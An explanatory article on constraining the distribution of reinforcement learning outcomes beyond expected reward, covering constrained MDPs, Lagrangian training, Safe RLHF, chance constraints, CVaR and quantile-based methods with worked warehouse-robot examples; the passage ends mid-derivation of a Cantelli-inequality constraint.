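# Constraining the distribution of a reinforcement learning policy's behaviour, beyond expected reward

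## What limits on average reward and average cost leave open

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers use it to train robot controllers, and AI companies use it to turn language models that only continue a text into assistants that follow instructions. Training maximises the total reward of a run, averaged over all the ways the run can go. When some behaviour is dangerous or expensive, the standard remedy is to count it in a separate penalty signal, called the cost, and limit the average cost.

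Policies with the same average reward and average cost can still behave differently. An agent that does a little harm in every run can have the same average cost as one that does a great deal of harm in one run out of a hundred. Similarly, a language model can earn the same average reward whether it answers a question in twenty different ways or always in the same way. Researchers have therefore developed distributional constraints, which are requirements on the distribution of outcomes or behaviour that a limit on one average cost does not capture. Some bound the probability or severity of bad outcomes. Others constrain how often the agent visits a state, how far it drifts from an earlier version of itself, or in what proportions it produces different outputs.

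### Policies, returns and frequencies

The agent's problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For example, a delivery robot might make ten trips a day across a warehouse, with each day counting as one episode. On each trip it can take the corridor, for a reward of 1, or the quicker route through the loading bay, for a reward of 2. People work in the bay, so each crossing also incurs a cost of 1. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one complete response.

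A policy is the rule, usually random, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The return is the total reward over an episode, and the cumulative cost is the total of the penalty signal. Suppose the robot crosses the bay with probability 0.3 on every trip, independently. Its expected return is 13 a day and its expected cumulative cost is 3. The daily cost varies, and is 0 on about 3% of days and above 6 on about 1%. A quantile is the smallest value that at least a given fraction of outcomes fall at or below. Here the 90% quantile of the cost is 5, because the cost is at most 4 on 85% of days and at most 5 on 95%.

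The occupancy measure records the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair. For the robot it is simply 0.7 for the corridor and 0.3 for the bay. In problems without a fixed end, researchers usually weight step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, and the occupancy measure carries the same weights:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

With γ = 0.9, a robot that spends its first step in the corridor and every later step in the bay has an occupancy of 0.1 in the corridor and 0.9 in the bay.

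KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In a single state, the divergence of a policy π from a reference policy is the sum over actions of π(a) · log(π(a) / ref(a)). If the reference takes the two routes equally often and the trained robot takes the corridor 90% of the time, the divergence of the trained policy from the reference is about 0.37. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.51, so the order matters. The divergence of the trained policy from the reference is infinite if the trained policy takes an action to which the reference gives probability zero.

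Most of the training methods that matter here adjust the parameters θ of a neural network that computes the action probabilities. They rest on the policy-gradient identity. For an episode of finite length without discounting, and with R for the return, the form in *Learning Novel Policies For Tasks* (2019) becomes

∇ E[R] = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In words: run the policy, look at what it did, and shift probability towards each action in proportion to how much reward followed from it. Nobody needs to differentiate the warehouse, or the human reader of a chatbot's answer, because everything on the right-hand side is something that one can estimate from sampled episodes. The identity does need one number per action, though. Whoever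 wants to impose a requirement on a whole distribution must find some way to turn it into such numbers.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds the cost signal and a limit d on its expected total. Writing C for the cumulative cost of an episode, the problem is to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace this formulation to Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph and set out the usual way of solving it. One folds the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, a weight on the violation:

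L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ · (E[C] − d)

For a fixed λ this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the reward r − λc in place of r. Training then alternates. It improves the policy for the current penalised reward, measures the average cost, and moves the multiplier by a small step η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (E[C] − d))

The penalty grows while the average cost is over the limit and shrinks while there is slack.

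The robot shows what this does. Let the limit be 3 a day. At λ = 0.5 a crossing of the bay still earns 1.5 after the penalty, against 1 for the corridor, so the best policy crosses on all ten trips, the cost is 10 and λ goes up. At λ = 1.2 a crossing earns only 0.8, the best policy never crosses, and λ comes down again. At exactly 1 the two routes pay the same, every mixture of them is optimal for the penalised reward, and only the limit itself picks out the policy that crosses 30% of the time. A robot that makes the same choice on every trip would cost either 0 or 10, which is why the best stationary policy in a CMDP may have to be random. The final value of λ also has a meaning. Raising the limit from 3 to 4 raises the best return from 13 to 14, so one unit of cost is worth one unit of return, and Kushwaha and colleagues accordingly read the multiplier as a price. (The swinging between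 too much cost and too little is a nuisance in real training too.)

What makes the problem tractable is that expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure. With discounting,

E[C] = (1 / (1 − γ)) · Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a)

and the expected return has the same form. The possible occupancy measures are themselves the solutions of linear equations, which say that the time spent in a state equals the time from starting there plus the time from arriving there out of other states. So the whole CMDP becomes a linear program, a type of problem for which fast and exact solvers exist. Having found the best x, one reads off the policy: π(a | s) is x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. The underlying fact, that state-action frequencies determine average costs, was common knowledge for finite problems by the time Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action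 Frequencies*, extended it to countably many states.

The same problem is not convex as a function of the policy, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that it has no duality gap. Choosing the multiplier well therefore gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly, which justifies the alternating updates in theory. However, the linear program requires known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states, and for a neural-network policy the alternating updates do not guarantee that even the average limit will hold. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also stress that a policy that is optimal for one starting distribution may not be optimal for another, which does not happen in an MDP without constraints.

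In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) attribute the popularity of expected-cost limits to the structure they share with the reward objective. Costs add up over steps just as rewards do, and the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations, so programmers can reuse nearly all of their existing methods.

### Safe RLHF

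Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when a user asks for help with something dangerous.

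Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers labelled each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, and ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model's output should be positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one.

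The requirement that Dai and colleagues wrote down to begin with was strict: the cost should be at most zero for every response to every prompt. They judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a limit on the expected cost. In the notation of Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, the problem is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

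for prompts x and responses y. The KL term, with weight β, keeps the model near the reference policy, here the model as it stood at the start of that round of training. Dai and colleagues set τ to 0 in their opening round and to −3 in the two that followed. They estimated the expected cost by a moving average of the cost model's outputs, and updated the logarithm of λ instead of λ itself, which keeps the multiplier positive. In their human evaluation the method worked well, cutting harmful responses from 53% to about 2.5%.

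Replacing a limit on every response with a limit on the average matters more here than it does for a robot, because these costs can be negative. Nine very bland responses at −1 offset one at +9, giving an average of zero. Tightening τ to −3 adds a margin, but low costs can still offset a high one, since nine responses at −5 and one at +15 average −3. Dai and colleagues describe the threshold as a control on the probability of harmful responses. In practice a lower threshold may well lower that probability, but the average alone does not bound it.

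### Two policies with the same average cost

Suppose two policies have the same expected return. Policy A incurs a cost of 1 in every episode. Policy B incurs a cost of 0 in 99% of episodes and 100 in the remaining 1%. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both satisfy an expected-cost limit of 1.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a cost above 10 | 0 | 1% |
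| 95% quantile of cost | 1 | 0 |
| 99.5% quantile of cost | 1 | 100 |
| Average over the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 100 |

The Lagrangian has the same value for A and B at every setting of the multiplier, so the objective favours neither policy. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) make the same observation in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* about the multiplier's update, which depends only on the gap between the average cost and the limit. The policies do look different in the samples used for training, but the difference is unhelpful. About 37% of the time, a batch of 100 episodes under policy B contains no costly episode, so the measured cost is 0 and the penalty goes down.

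A limit on expected cost still limits how often large costs occur. If costs cannot be negative, an average of 1 means that a cost of 100 or more has a probability of at most 1%, since anything more frequent would push the average over 1. Policy B reaches that bound exactly. If cost stands for electricity, and the operator runs a million episodes and pays one bill, A and B are equally good. The average is misleading when a single large loss, such as a collision, is worse than many small ones that add up to it. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to register this difference "expectation myopia". Replacing the average with another measure does not always help, since policy B looks better than policy A by the 95% quantile in the table.

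Trained policies can meet a limit on average cost and still have episodes with very high costs. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. On a task in which a robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards, constrained policy optimisation had an average cost of 19, within the budget, over three training runs with 100 test episodes each. The worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the policy had largely stopped doing the task, with a return of 2.9. Three of the other algorithms had returns of about 25, but their average costs of 47 to 52 exceeded the budget.

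The choice of cost signal can be part of the problem. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to enforce a probability limit through an average one. The requirement is that, in an episode of N steps, the agent enters an unsafe state at any point with probability at most δ. Each unsafe step is given a cost of 1 − δ/N and each safe step a cost of −δ/N, and the expected total must be at most zero. Without discounting, this limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ, so the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most δ. The converse does not hold. With δ = 1%, a policy that enters an unsafe state in one episode out of 200 and stays there for ten steps meets the probability requirement, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, five times what the average limit allows. Policies A and B raise another difficulty, because whether an episode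 has cost more than 10 depends on everything that has happened in it. A per-step cost can capture this only if the state includes the running total.

### Episodes, frequencies and mixes of outputs

Constraints that go beyond an average can apply to the outcome of an episode, the long-run frequency of states and actions, or the mix of outputs across repeated samples.

A constraint on how often the robot uses the bay cannot separate the following three rules, but a constraint on the outcome of an episode can. The robot's original policy tosses a weighted coin before each trip to decide whether to cross the bay. The second rule tosses the coin once each morning and crosses on all ten trips or on none. The third crosses on the first three trips of every day and no others. All three have an expected return of 13 and an expected cost of 3, and under each the robot crosses the bay on 30% of its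 trips on average. But the daily cost exceeds 6 on 1% of days under the first rule, on 30% of days under the second, and never under the third.

How often a policy visits each state can matter even when it doesn't affect reward or cost. Suppose the robot also patrols twenty aisles, and the owner wants each one covered about equally often. Every patrol earns the same reward at the same cost, so the distribution of daily totals is the same whether the robot spreads its visits across the aisles or patrols only one. The owner's requirement is therefore a constraint on the occupancy measure itself.

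The mix of outputs matters mainly for language models. Suppose a model is asked many times for a short story about a nurse, and the nurse is a woman in every story. No single story is at fault, so there is no reason for a reward model that scores stories one at a time to mark any of them down. A developer who wants the nurse to be a man in half the stories is constraining the whole set. KL divergence from a reference policy also depends on the mix of outputs when it is computed over whole responses, because it compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to every possible response.

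For the nurse stories, an average can partly express the requirement, because "half of them" describes the average of a yes-or-no feature. But it matters which responses are averaged. Across a hundred different prompts, a model can reach 50% by always writing about a woman for fifty of them and always about a man for the rest, so that the gender never varies among responses to the same prompt. To rule that out, the developer has to impose the proportion for each prompt and measure it across several responses to that prompt.

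## Which requirements on a distribution a reward function can express

Consider a problem with one state and two actions. Action 1 pays 1, action 2 pays 0, and the agent may take action 1 at most 30% of the time. A designer might hope to drop the limit and choose better numbers for the two rewards. Call the new rewards r₁ and r₂, and let p be the probability of action 1. The expected reward per step is then

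p · r₁ + (1 − p) · r₂ = r₂ + p · (r₁ − r₂)

which is a straight line in p. If r₁ is larger, the best p is 1, and if r₂ is larger, the best p is 0. If the two are equal, every p does equally well, and 0.3 has no advantage over 0.9. So no pair of numbers makes the 30/70 mixture the only best policy.

A CMDP does this easily. Action 1 gets a cost of 1 and action 2 a cost of 0 (an indicator cost, which records only whether something happened). The expected cost is then p, so with a limit of 0.3 the agent earns the most reward at exactly p = 0.3. As with the warehouse robot, the Lagrange multiplier settles at 1, where the two actions have equal penalised rewards.

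Larger problems have the same geometry. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes its corners as the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. A reward is a linear function on this polytope, so at least one corner always maximizes it. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, use this fact to prove that for some objectives no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. Their example is entropy, which is highest when the agent spreads its time as evenly as it can.

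There are two ways around the obstacle. One is to let the reward depend on the policy's own probabilities. If the agent also earns −β · log π(a) for each action it takes, the best policy is a unique mixture, and setting r₁ − r₂ to about −0.85β gives action 1 a probability of 30%. But that probability changes whenever the gap between the rewards does. The other way is to add memory to the state. For example, if the state includes a count of how often the agent has used action 1 in the current block of ten steps, the reward for action 1 can be 1 for the first three uses and −1 after that. A deterministic policy can then use action 1 exactly 30% of the time.

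### Rankings that no reward reproduces

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines when a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can replace a goal. To count as a replacement, the reward must rank all policies in the same order as the goal does. A weaker standard would require only that the desired policy be optimal, and any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because training in a complex environment rarely finds an optimal policy, so the order of the suboptimal policies matters too.

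Their first theorem shows that a single reward can reproduce a goal built from several rewards only if that goal amounts to a weighted sum of them. A single reward therefore can't express the goal of maximising the worst of several rewards, or the constrained goal "reach a threshold on the first reward, then maximise the second". The only exceptions are trivial cases where the two rewards already rank policies identically, or where the threshold is so high or so low that it separates no policies. In the two-action problem, the constrained ranking rises as p goes from 0 to 0.3 and falls from there to 1, which a single reward can't reproduce because its expected value is a straight line in p. The theorem doesn't count against the Lagrangian method, which adjusts its reward during training and never needs one reward to rank all policies correctly.

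The second theorem is about risk. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious designer may prefer the sure 5. Economists usually handle this by maximising the average of a concave function of the total, such as its square root, which gives the sure 5 a score of 2.2 and the gamble 1.7. Skalse and Abate prove that no second reward has a total equal to the square root of the first reward's total. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards put all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, one total must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

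The phrase "all infinite sequences" matters here because it includes sequences that cannot occur in the given environment. Skalse and Abate point out that a designer can construct any transformation of the total in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, because the state then shows everything that has happened, including the reward so far.

The third class is modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point. In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly. For example, if the designer knows which states the agent cannot return from, the reward can penalise entering them. But no single reward works in every environment, unless the task's dependence on the environment makes no difference to how it ranks policies.

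### What dynamic programming can optimise exactly

Dynamic programming solves a known MDP backwards. It finds the best action in each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on, and it never revisits a choice. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, determined which summaries of the return this procedure can optimise when episodes have a fixed length and there is no discounting. Among summaries that change continuously with the distribution, only the mean and the exponential utility qualify, along with anything that ranks distributions in the same way. Written for a cumulative cost C, the exponential utility is

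U(C) = (1 / λ) · log E[exp(λC)]

where a positive λ (here a setting for risk aversion, not a multiplier) gives extra weight to high costs, and U approaches the mean as λ approaches 0. It separates policies A and B from the earlier table, which an expected-cost limit treats alike. With λ = 0.05, policy A scores 1 and policy B, with its rare cost of 100, scores about 18.

Working backwards requires two properties, and quantiles lack the one that Marthe and colleagues call independence. Suppose a robot in room A can accept a certain cost of 5, or take a gamble with an 85% chance of costing 0 and a 15% chance of costing 10. Judged by the 90% quantile, the certain cost is better, at 5 against 10. Now suppose the robot has a 50% chance of entering room A and otherwise enters room B, where the cost is 0. Over the whole episode, the gamble leads to a cost of 10 only 7.5% of the time, so its 90% quantile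 is 0, while the certain cost still has a 90% quantile of 5. The right choice in room A therefore depends on what would have happened in room B, which a procedure that settles each room separately cannot take into account.

The other property is that costs already incurred must not change the ranking of the options that remain. Averages of most functions fail here. If only a total above 10 matters, a further cost of 2 is harmless after 3 and decisive after 9. The exponential passes because

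exp(λ(c + Z)) = exp(λc) · exp(λZ)

so a past cost c multiplies the score of every future Z by the same positive number. The mean passes because c adds the same amount to every option. Keeping the full distribution of future returns in each state, as distributional reinforcement learning does, adds nothing to the list, since the obstacle lies in how the procedure makes its choices. With discounting even the exponential fails in its simple form, because its risk parameter has to change from step to step.

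The exponential's special status is of limited use for constraints. Suppose a designer maximises expected reward subject to a limit on E[exp(λC)]. Once the agent has incurred a cost of c, the Lagrangian multiplies the future exponential cost by exp(λc) but leaves future reward unscaled, so the best action depends on c.

### Adding the running cost to the state

If the right action depends on what has already happened, the agent needs to know that history. State augmentation provides it by adding a running total of reward to the state. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces the idea back to at least 1977. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a small example of the benefit, in which the agent's total reward must have zero variance. The agent can quit with 0, or continue, in which case it receives 0 or 1 with equal probability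 and then chooses whether to take a further 0 or 1. It has to quit unless it can see the first reward, in which case it can choose the opposite amount and always end with 1.

In 2011 Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, applied the technique to CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. They used the known identity that CVaR is the smallest value, over all thresholds s, of s plus 1/α times the expected cost in excess of s. So for a fixed s, the task is to minimise the expected excess.

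The agent's state becomes the pair (x, s), where x is the original state and s is the remaining threshold. After a step with cost c, the new threshold is s − c, or (s − c)/γ with discounting, where dividing by γ expresses the remainder in the next step's units. In the new problem, the agent incurs a cost only at the end, equal to the amount by which s has fallen below zero. If the warehouse robot starts the day with s = 4 and crosses the loading bay six times, it ends at s = −2 and incurs a cost of 2, the excess of 6 over 4. This is an ordinary MDP with an expected cost, so dynamic programming solves it. Because s is part of the state, one run gives the answer for every starting threshold. A search over those thresholds then finds the one with the smallest CVaR.

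Bäuerle and Ott prove that the inner problem has an optimal policy that depends only on x and s, even when policies may use every past state and action.

Changing the final reward gives other objectives. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses a final reward of 1 if the remaining budget is at least zero and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is the probability of staying within budget. The main drawback is that the state must also include the running total. For ten trips that each cost 0 or 1, this total has a manageable eleven possible values, but with real-valued costs it has infinitely many. Marthe and colleagues describe the resulting algorithms as much more computationally demanding in practice.

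### Distributional dynamic programming

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas. Its method adds the running total, called the "stock", to the state and predicts the whole distribution of future returns from each augmented state. With a fixed episode length and no discounting, it can optimise the average of essentially any function f of the total.

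An ordinary reward can also express these objectives. If the reward at each step is f(new total) − f(old total), the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards sum to f(final total) − f(initial total). Skalse and Abate's theorem about risk still holds, because it assumes that the total is not added to the state.

With discounting, a reward function can express fewer of these requirements. It can still express the mean, the average distance from a target and the average shortfall below a target, and the average shortfall gives CVaR through Bäuerle and Ott's search. It can no longer express the probability of exceeding a threshold when episodes have no fixed end. For example, suppose an agent can either wait and receive nothing or stop and receive 1, and the objective is the probability that its return is above zero. Waiting one more step never lowers that probability as long as the agent stops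 later, so each postponement looks optimal, but an agent that always postpones never receives anything.

A reward function also cannot express the requirement that returns match a whole target distribution. Suppose the target is a return of 0 or 1 with equal probability. A policy that always gets 0 and a policy that always gets 1 are equally far from the target, but an even mixture of the two matches it exactly. This is the same difficulty as in the 30/70 example, applied to the distribution of returns.

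Ávila Pires and colleagues also tested a trade-off between speed and a constraint on the return. They trained a neural-network agent on a four-by-four grid with two exits. One exit is three steps away, but the agent loses 6 points on the way. The other is five steps away, and the agent loses nothing. A corner cell gives the agent 1 point for each step it spends there. The agent had to leave quickly with at least a set number of points, and its objective subtracted any shortfall multiplied by a weight of 50 or 500. The same trained agent handled every requirement, because the requirement is set through the starting stock.

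| Points required | Steps an optimal agent needs | Steps taken, weight 50 | Average shortfall, weight 50 | Steps taken, weight 500 | Average shortfall, weight 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | at most 10 | 10.8 | 0.05 | 13.0 | 0.00 |
| At least 1 | at most 8 | 11.6 | 0.20 | 11.8 | 0.00 |
| At least 0 | 5 | 5.9 | 0.00 | 12.1 | 0.00 |
| At least −7 | 3 | 3.4 | 0.00 | 6.0 | 0.00 |

The heavier weight nearly eliminated the shortfall but made the agent much too cautious. It took 12 steps where 5 would do, and it avoided the short route even when it was allowed to lose 7 points. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute this to small errors in the predicted distribution, which a large weight amplifies. The weight also sets a fixed penalty on the shortfall rather than a limit. An average shortfall of zero means that the agent meets the requirement with probability one, but the method offers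 no direct way to require a probability of 95%.

They leave several problems open, including a theory of distributional dynamic programming with constraints comparable to the one for CMDPs. They also do not know exactly which objectives the method can handle when rewards are discounted and there is no fixed end. Their agent always picks a single best action, so it cannot handle objectives that only randomized policies can optimize.

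### Linear, convex and non-convex requirements

If a coin toss before each episode decides which of two policies to run, the distribution of outcomes is the average of the two policies' distributions. A quantity is linear in the distribution if its value for such a mixture is always the average of its values for the two policies, and convex if it is never more than that average. When both policies stay within an upper limit on a linear or convex quantity, the mixture does too, but it may exceed the limit if the quantity is not convex.

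| Requirement | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 at most 30% of the time | Linear | A frequency is the average of a yes-or-no feature |
| Cost above budget with probability at most δ | Linear | The same, once the state includes the running cost |
| KL divergence from a reference at most ε | Convex | Mixing never raises the divergence above the average |
| Every quantile of cost no worse than a reference's | Convex | It combines many linear limits, one for each cost level |
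| Variance of cost at most v | Non-convex | Differences between the two policies add variance |
| CVaR of cost at most d | Non-convex | The worst outcomes of both policies collect in the tail |

Zahavy and colleagues treat the convex cases as one family, which includes imitating an expert and spreading visits evenly. The KL entry also applies to a divergence computed in each state and averaged over visits, because *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that any convex penalty on the policy's action probabilities stays convex in the occupancy measure.

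A limit on a quantile is linear in the distribution, even though, as discussed above, dynamic programming fails for quantiles. Requiring the 95% quantile of cost to be at most 10 is the same as requiring the cost to exceed 10 with probability at most 5%, and this probability is linear in the distribution because the threshold of 10 is fixed in advance.

Variance is the simplest non-convex case. A policy that always costs 0 and one that always costs 10 both have a variance of zero, but tossing a coin between them gives a variance of 25. With α = 10%, a policy that always costs 4 and one that costs 10 in 4% of episodes and 0 in the rest both have a CVaR of 4. Tossing a coin between them gives a CVaR of 5.2, because the worst tenth of episodes consists of the 2% that cost 10 and another 8% that cost 4. CVaR is known in finance as a convex risk measure, but that convexity refers to a different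 kind of mixing, where an investor holds half of each asset and a gain on one can offset a loss on the other.

Fixing one more number makes both non-convex limits linear. This number is the threshold s for CVaR and the mean m for variance, whose limit becomes E[C²] ≤ v + m². If the augmented state is small enough, a designer can therefore scan over values of that number and solve a linear problem for each.

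Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that deciding whether any policy meets a limit on variance is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. In their construction, half of all episodes end at once with a total reward of zero. In the others, the agent goes through a list of whole numbers and adds or subtracts each one. The variance is zero only if the agent can split the list into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known hard problem. Their algorithms work well when there are few possible totals. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes the problem as lacking an efficient method.

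### Linear in the distribution, non-convex in the policy

Even a linear limit on the distribution can be awkward for a program that adjusts action probabilities directly, because averaging two policies that meet the limit can produce one that breaks it. Suppose the robot enters the bay with probability p, then drives fast with probability q, and has an accident if it does both. The chance of an accident is p · q, and the limit is 25%. A robot that always enters and drives fast a quarter of the time meets the limit, as does one that enters a quarter of the time and then always drives fast. Averaging their probabilities gives p = q = 0.625 and an accident rate of 39%.

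Tossing a coin between the two robots keeps the rate at 25%. The single policy with the same frequencies enters 62.5% of the time and, once inside, drives fast 40% of the time. It drives fast only 40% of the time because most entries come from the first robot, which usually drives slowly. Averaging the robots' action probabilities instead of their frequencies would ignore this and give 62.5%. Problems that become convex after a change of variables, here from probabilities to frequencies, have hidden convexity. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) includes reinforcement learning with convex objectives among these problems.

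A neural network adds another step between the parameters and the frequencies. For example, a very small network with two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, might choose action 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−θ₁θ₂)). The settings (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give 27%, within the 30% limit. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the probability is 50%, which exceeds the limit.

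## Limits on the probability of exceeding a cost budget

A limit on how often the cost may exceed a budget is linear in the distribution of outcomes, but training a policy to respect it is still difficult. The name for this requirement is a chance constraint. With C for the cumulative cost of an episode, d for the budget and δ for the allowed probability, it reads

Pr(C > d) ≤ δ

Equivalently, the (1 − δ) quantile of the cost must be at most d.

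With a budget of 10, policy A from the earlier table satisfies the constraint for every δ because it always costs 1. Policy B costs 100 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise, so it satisfies the constraint at δ = 0.01, where the relevant quantile is 0, but violates it at δ = 0.001, where the quantile is 100. Raising the rare cost from 100 to a million would raise policy B's average cost from 1 to 10,000 but change neither result, because a chance constraint limits how often the cost exceeds the budget, regardless of by how much. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider this kind of constraint right for the maker of a self-driving car, who has to guarantee a probability of accident, but not for an insurer setting a premium, who needs the average size of the worst losses.

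A limit on the expected cost can still let many episodes exceed that limit. In three simulated tasks, a robot drives to a series of goals over 1,000 steps and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it touches an obstacle. A standard Lagrangian method with a limit of 15 on the expected cost kept the average near 15, but about 35% of its episodes cost more than 15.

### The weak signal from counting violations

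The obvious way to train on a chance constraint is to give each episode a score I, which is 1 if the cost exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. The average of I is the violation probability, so the policy-gradient identity applies:

∇ Pr(C > d) = E[ I · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The fraction of sampled episodes that exceed the budget is a correct but noisy estimate of the violation probability, because every episode within the budget contributes zero. Tangri and Calliess (2026) measure this noise in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* by the relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. For a violation probability p estimated from N episodes, it is (1 − p)/(pN), so it grows as the policy gets safer and p falls. With p = 1% and 100 episodes, it is about 1, which means the typical error is about as large as the probability itself. With p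 = 0.1%, the same relative accuracy takes about 1,000 episodes.

The score also records only whether an episode exceeds the budget. With a budget of 10, an episode with a total cost of 9.9 gets the same score as one with a cost of zero, so the scores from a batch without violations don't show whether the policy is close to the limit.

### Training on the quantile

One remedy is to lower the quantile instead of the violation probability. The policy-gradient identity does not apply directly to a quantile, because a quantile is not an expected sum of per-step costs. Jung and colleagues therefore add a correction to the cost of each step, chosen so that the expected total of the corrected costs is close to the quantile. The correction raises the cost of steps that make a total near the quantile more likely. Computing it requires an estimate of the shape of the upper tail, so a neural network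 predicts several quantiles of the future cost in each state, and the algorithm fits a Weibull distribution to the highest of them. The theory assumes deterministic transitions, but in the robot tasks the method kept the share of episodes over budget close to its targets of 10% and 20%.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid fitting a curve. If q is the current (1 − δ) quantile and f(q) is the probability density of the cost there, then

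∇q = ∇ Pr(C > q) / f(q)

where the derivative on the right treats the threshold q as fixed. The density is hard to estimate but always positive, so they drop it and keep the direction. The result is the violation gradient again, with the budget replaced by the policy's own quantile. By definition a share δ of episodes exceeds that quantile, so the signal does not fade when violations of the budget itself become rare. It still rests on only one episode in a thousand if δ is 0.001. Li and colleagues tested δ at 5% and 10%.

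They also changed how the Lagrange multiplier is updated. Suppose the budget is 15 and the quantile is 60 early in training. Without this change, the multiplier rises in proportion to the gap of 45. Once the policy is safe, the multiplier can fall only in proportion to a gap of at most 15, because costs cannot be negative. The penalty therefore stays too high for a long time, which makes the policy too cautious. Their "tilted" update uses a small step when the multiplier rises and a large one when it falls, for as long as most of the measured quantiles are over the budget.

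With δ = 5%, the average return was 14.2 on the simplest robot task and 12.5 on the next, compared with 2.1 and 3.5 for the method of Jung and colleagues. Without the tilt, the returns were 10.3 and 5.3, so on the second task most of the gain came from the multiplier, not the new gradient. The policies of Li and colleagues stayed within budget in 95%, 94% and 93% of episodes on the three tasks, and those of the older method in 97%, 97% and 94%. Li and colleagues count being closer to the 95% target as a further advantage, but the target is a minimum, and their policies fell below it on two tasks while the older method did so on one.

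### A bound from the mean and the variance

Another remedy replaces the violation probability with an upper bound estimated using every episode. Tangri and Calliess use Cantelli's inequality, which depends only on the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost. It follows from Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity is at least k by its mean divided by k.

Suppose μ is below the budget, and let t = d − μ. For any u ≥ 0, a cost of d or more makes (C − μ + u)² at least (t + u)². The mean of that square is σ² + u², so the probability is at most (σ² + u²)/(t + u)². This is smallest at u = σ²/t, which gives

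Pr(C > d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²)

Policy B has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01 × 100² − 1² = 99. With a budget of 10, Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of 99/(99 + 81) = 0.55, while the true probability is 0.01. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can do better, because a cost of 10 with probability 0.55 and −10 with probability 0.45 has the same mean and variance and reaches 10 in 55% of episodes. Markov's inequality applied to the cost itself rules this case out by using the fact that costs are never negative, and it gives B a better bound of 0.1. For policy A, whose cost never varies, Markov's inequality again gives 0.1, but Cantelli's gives 0.

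To enforce a chance constraint through this bound, one requires the bound to be at most δ, which means

(1/δ − 1) · σ² ≤ (d − μ)² and μ ≤ d

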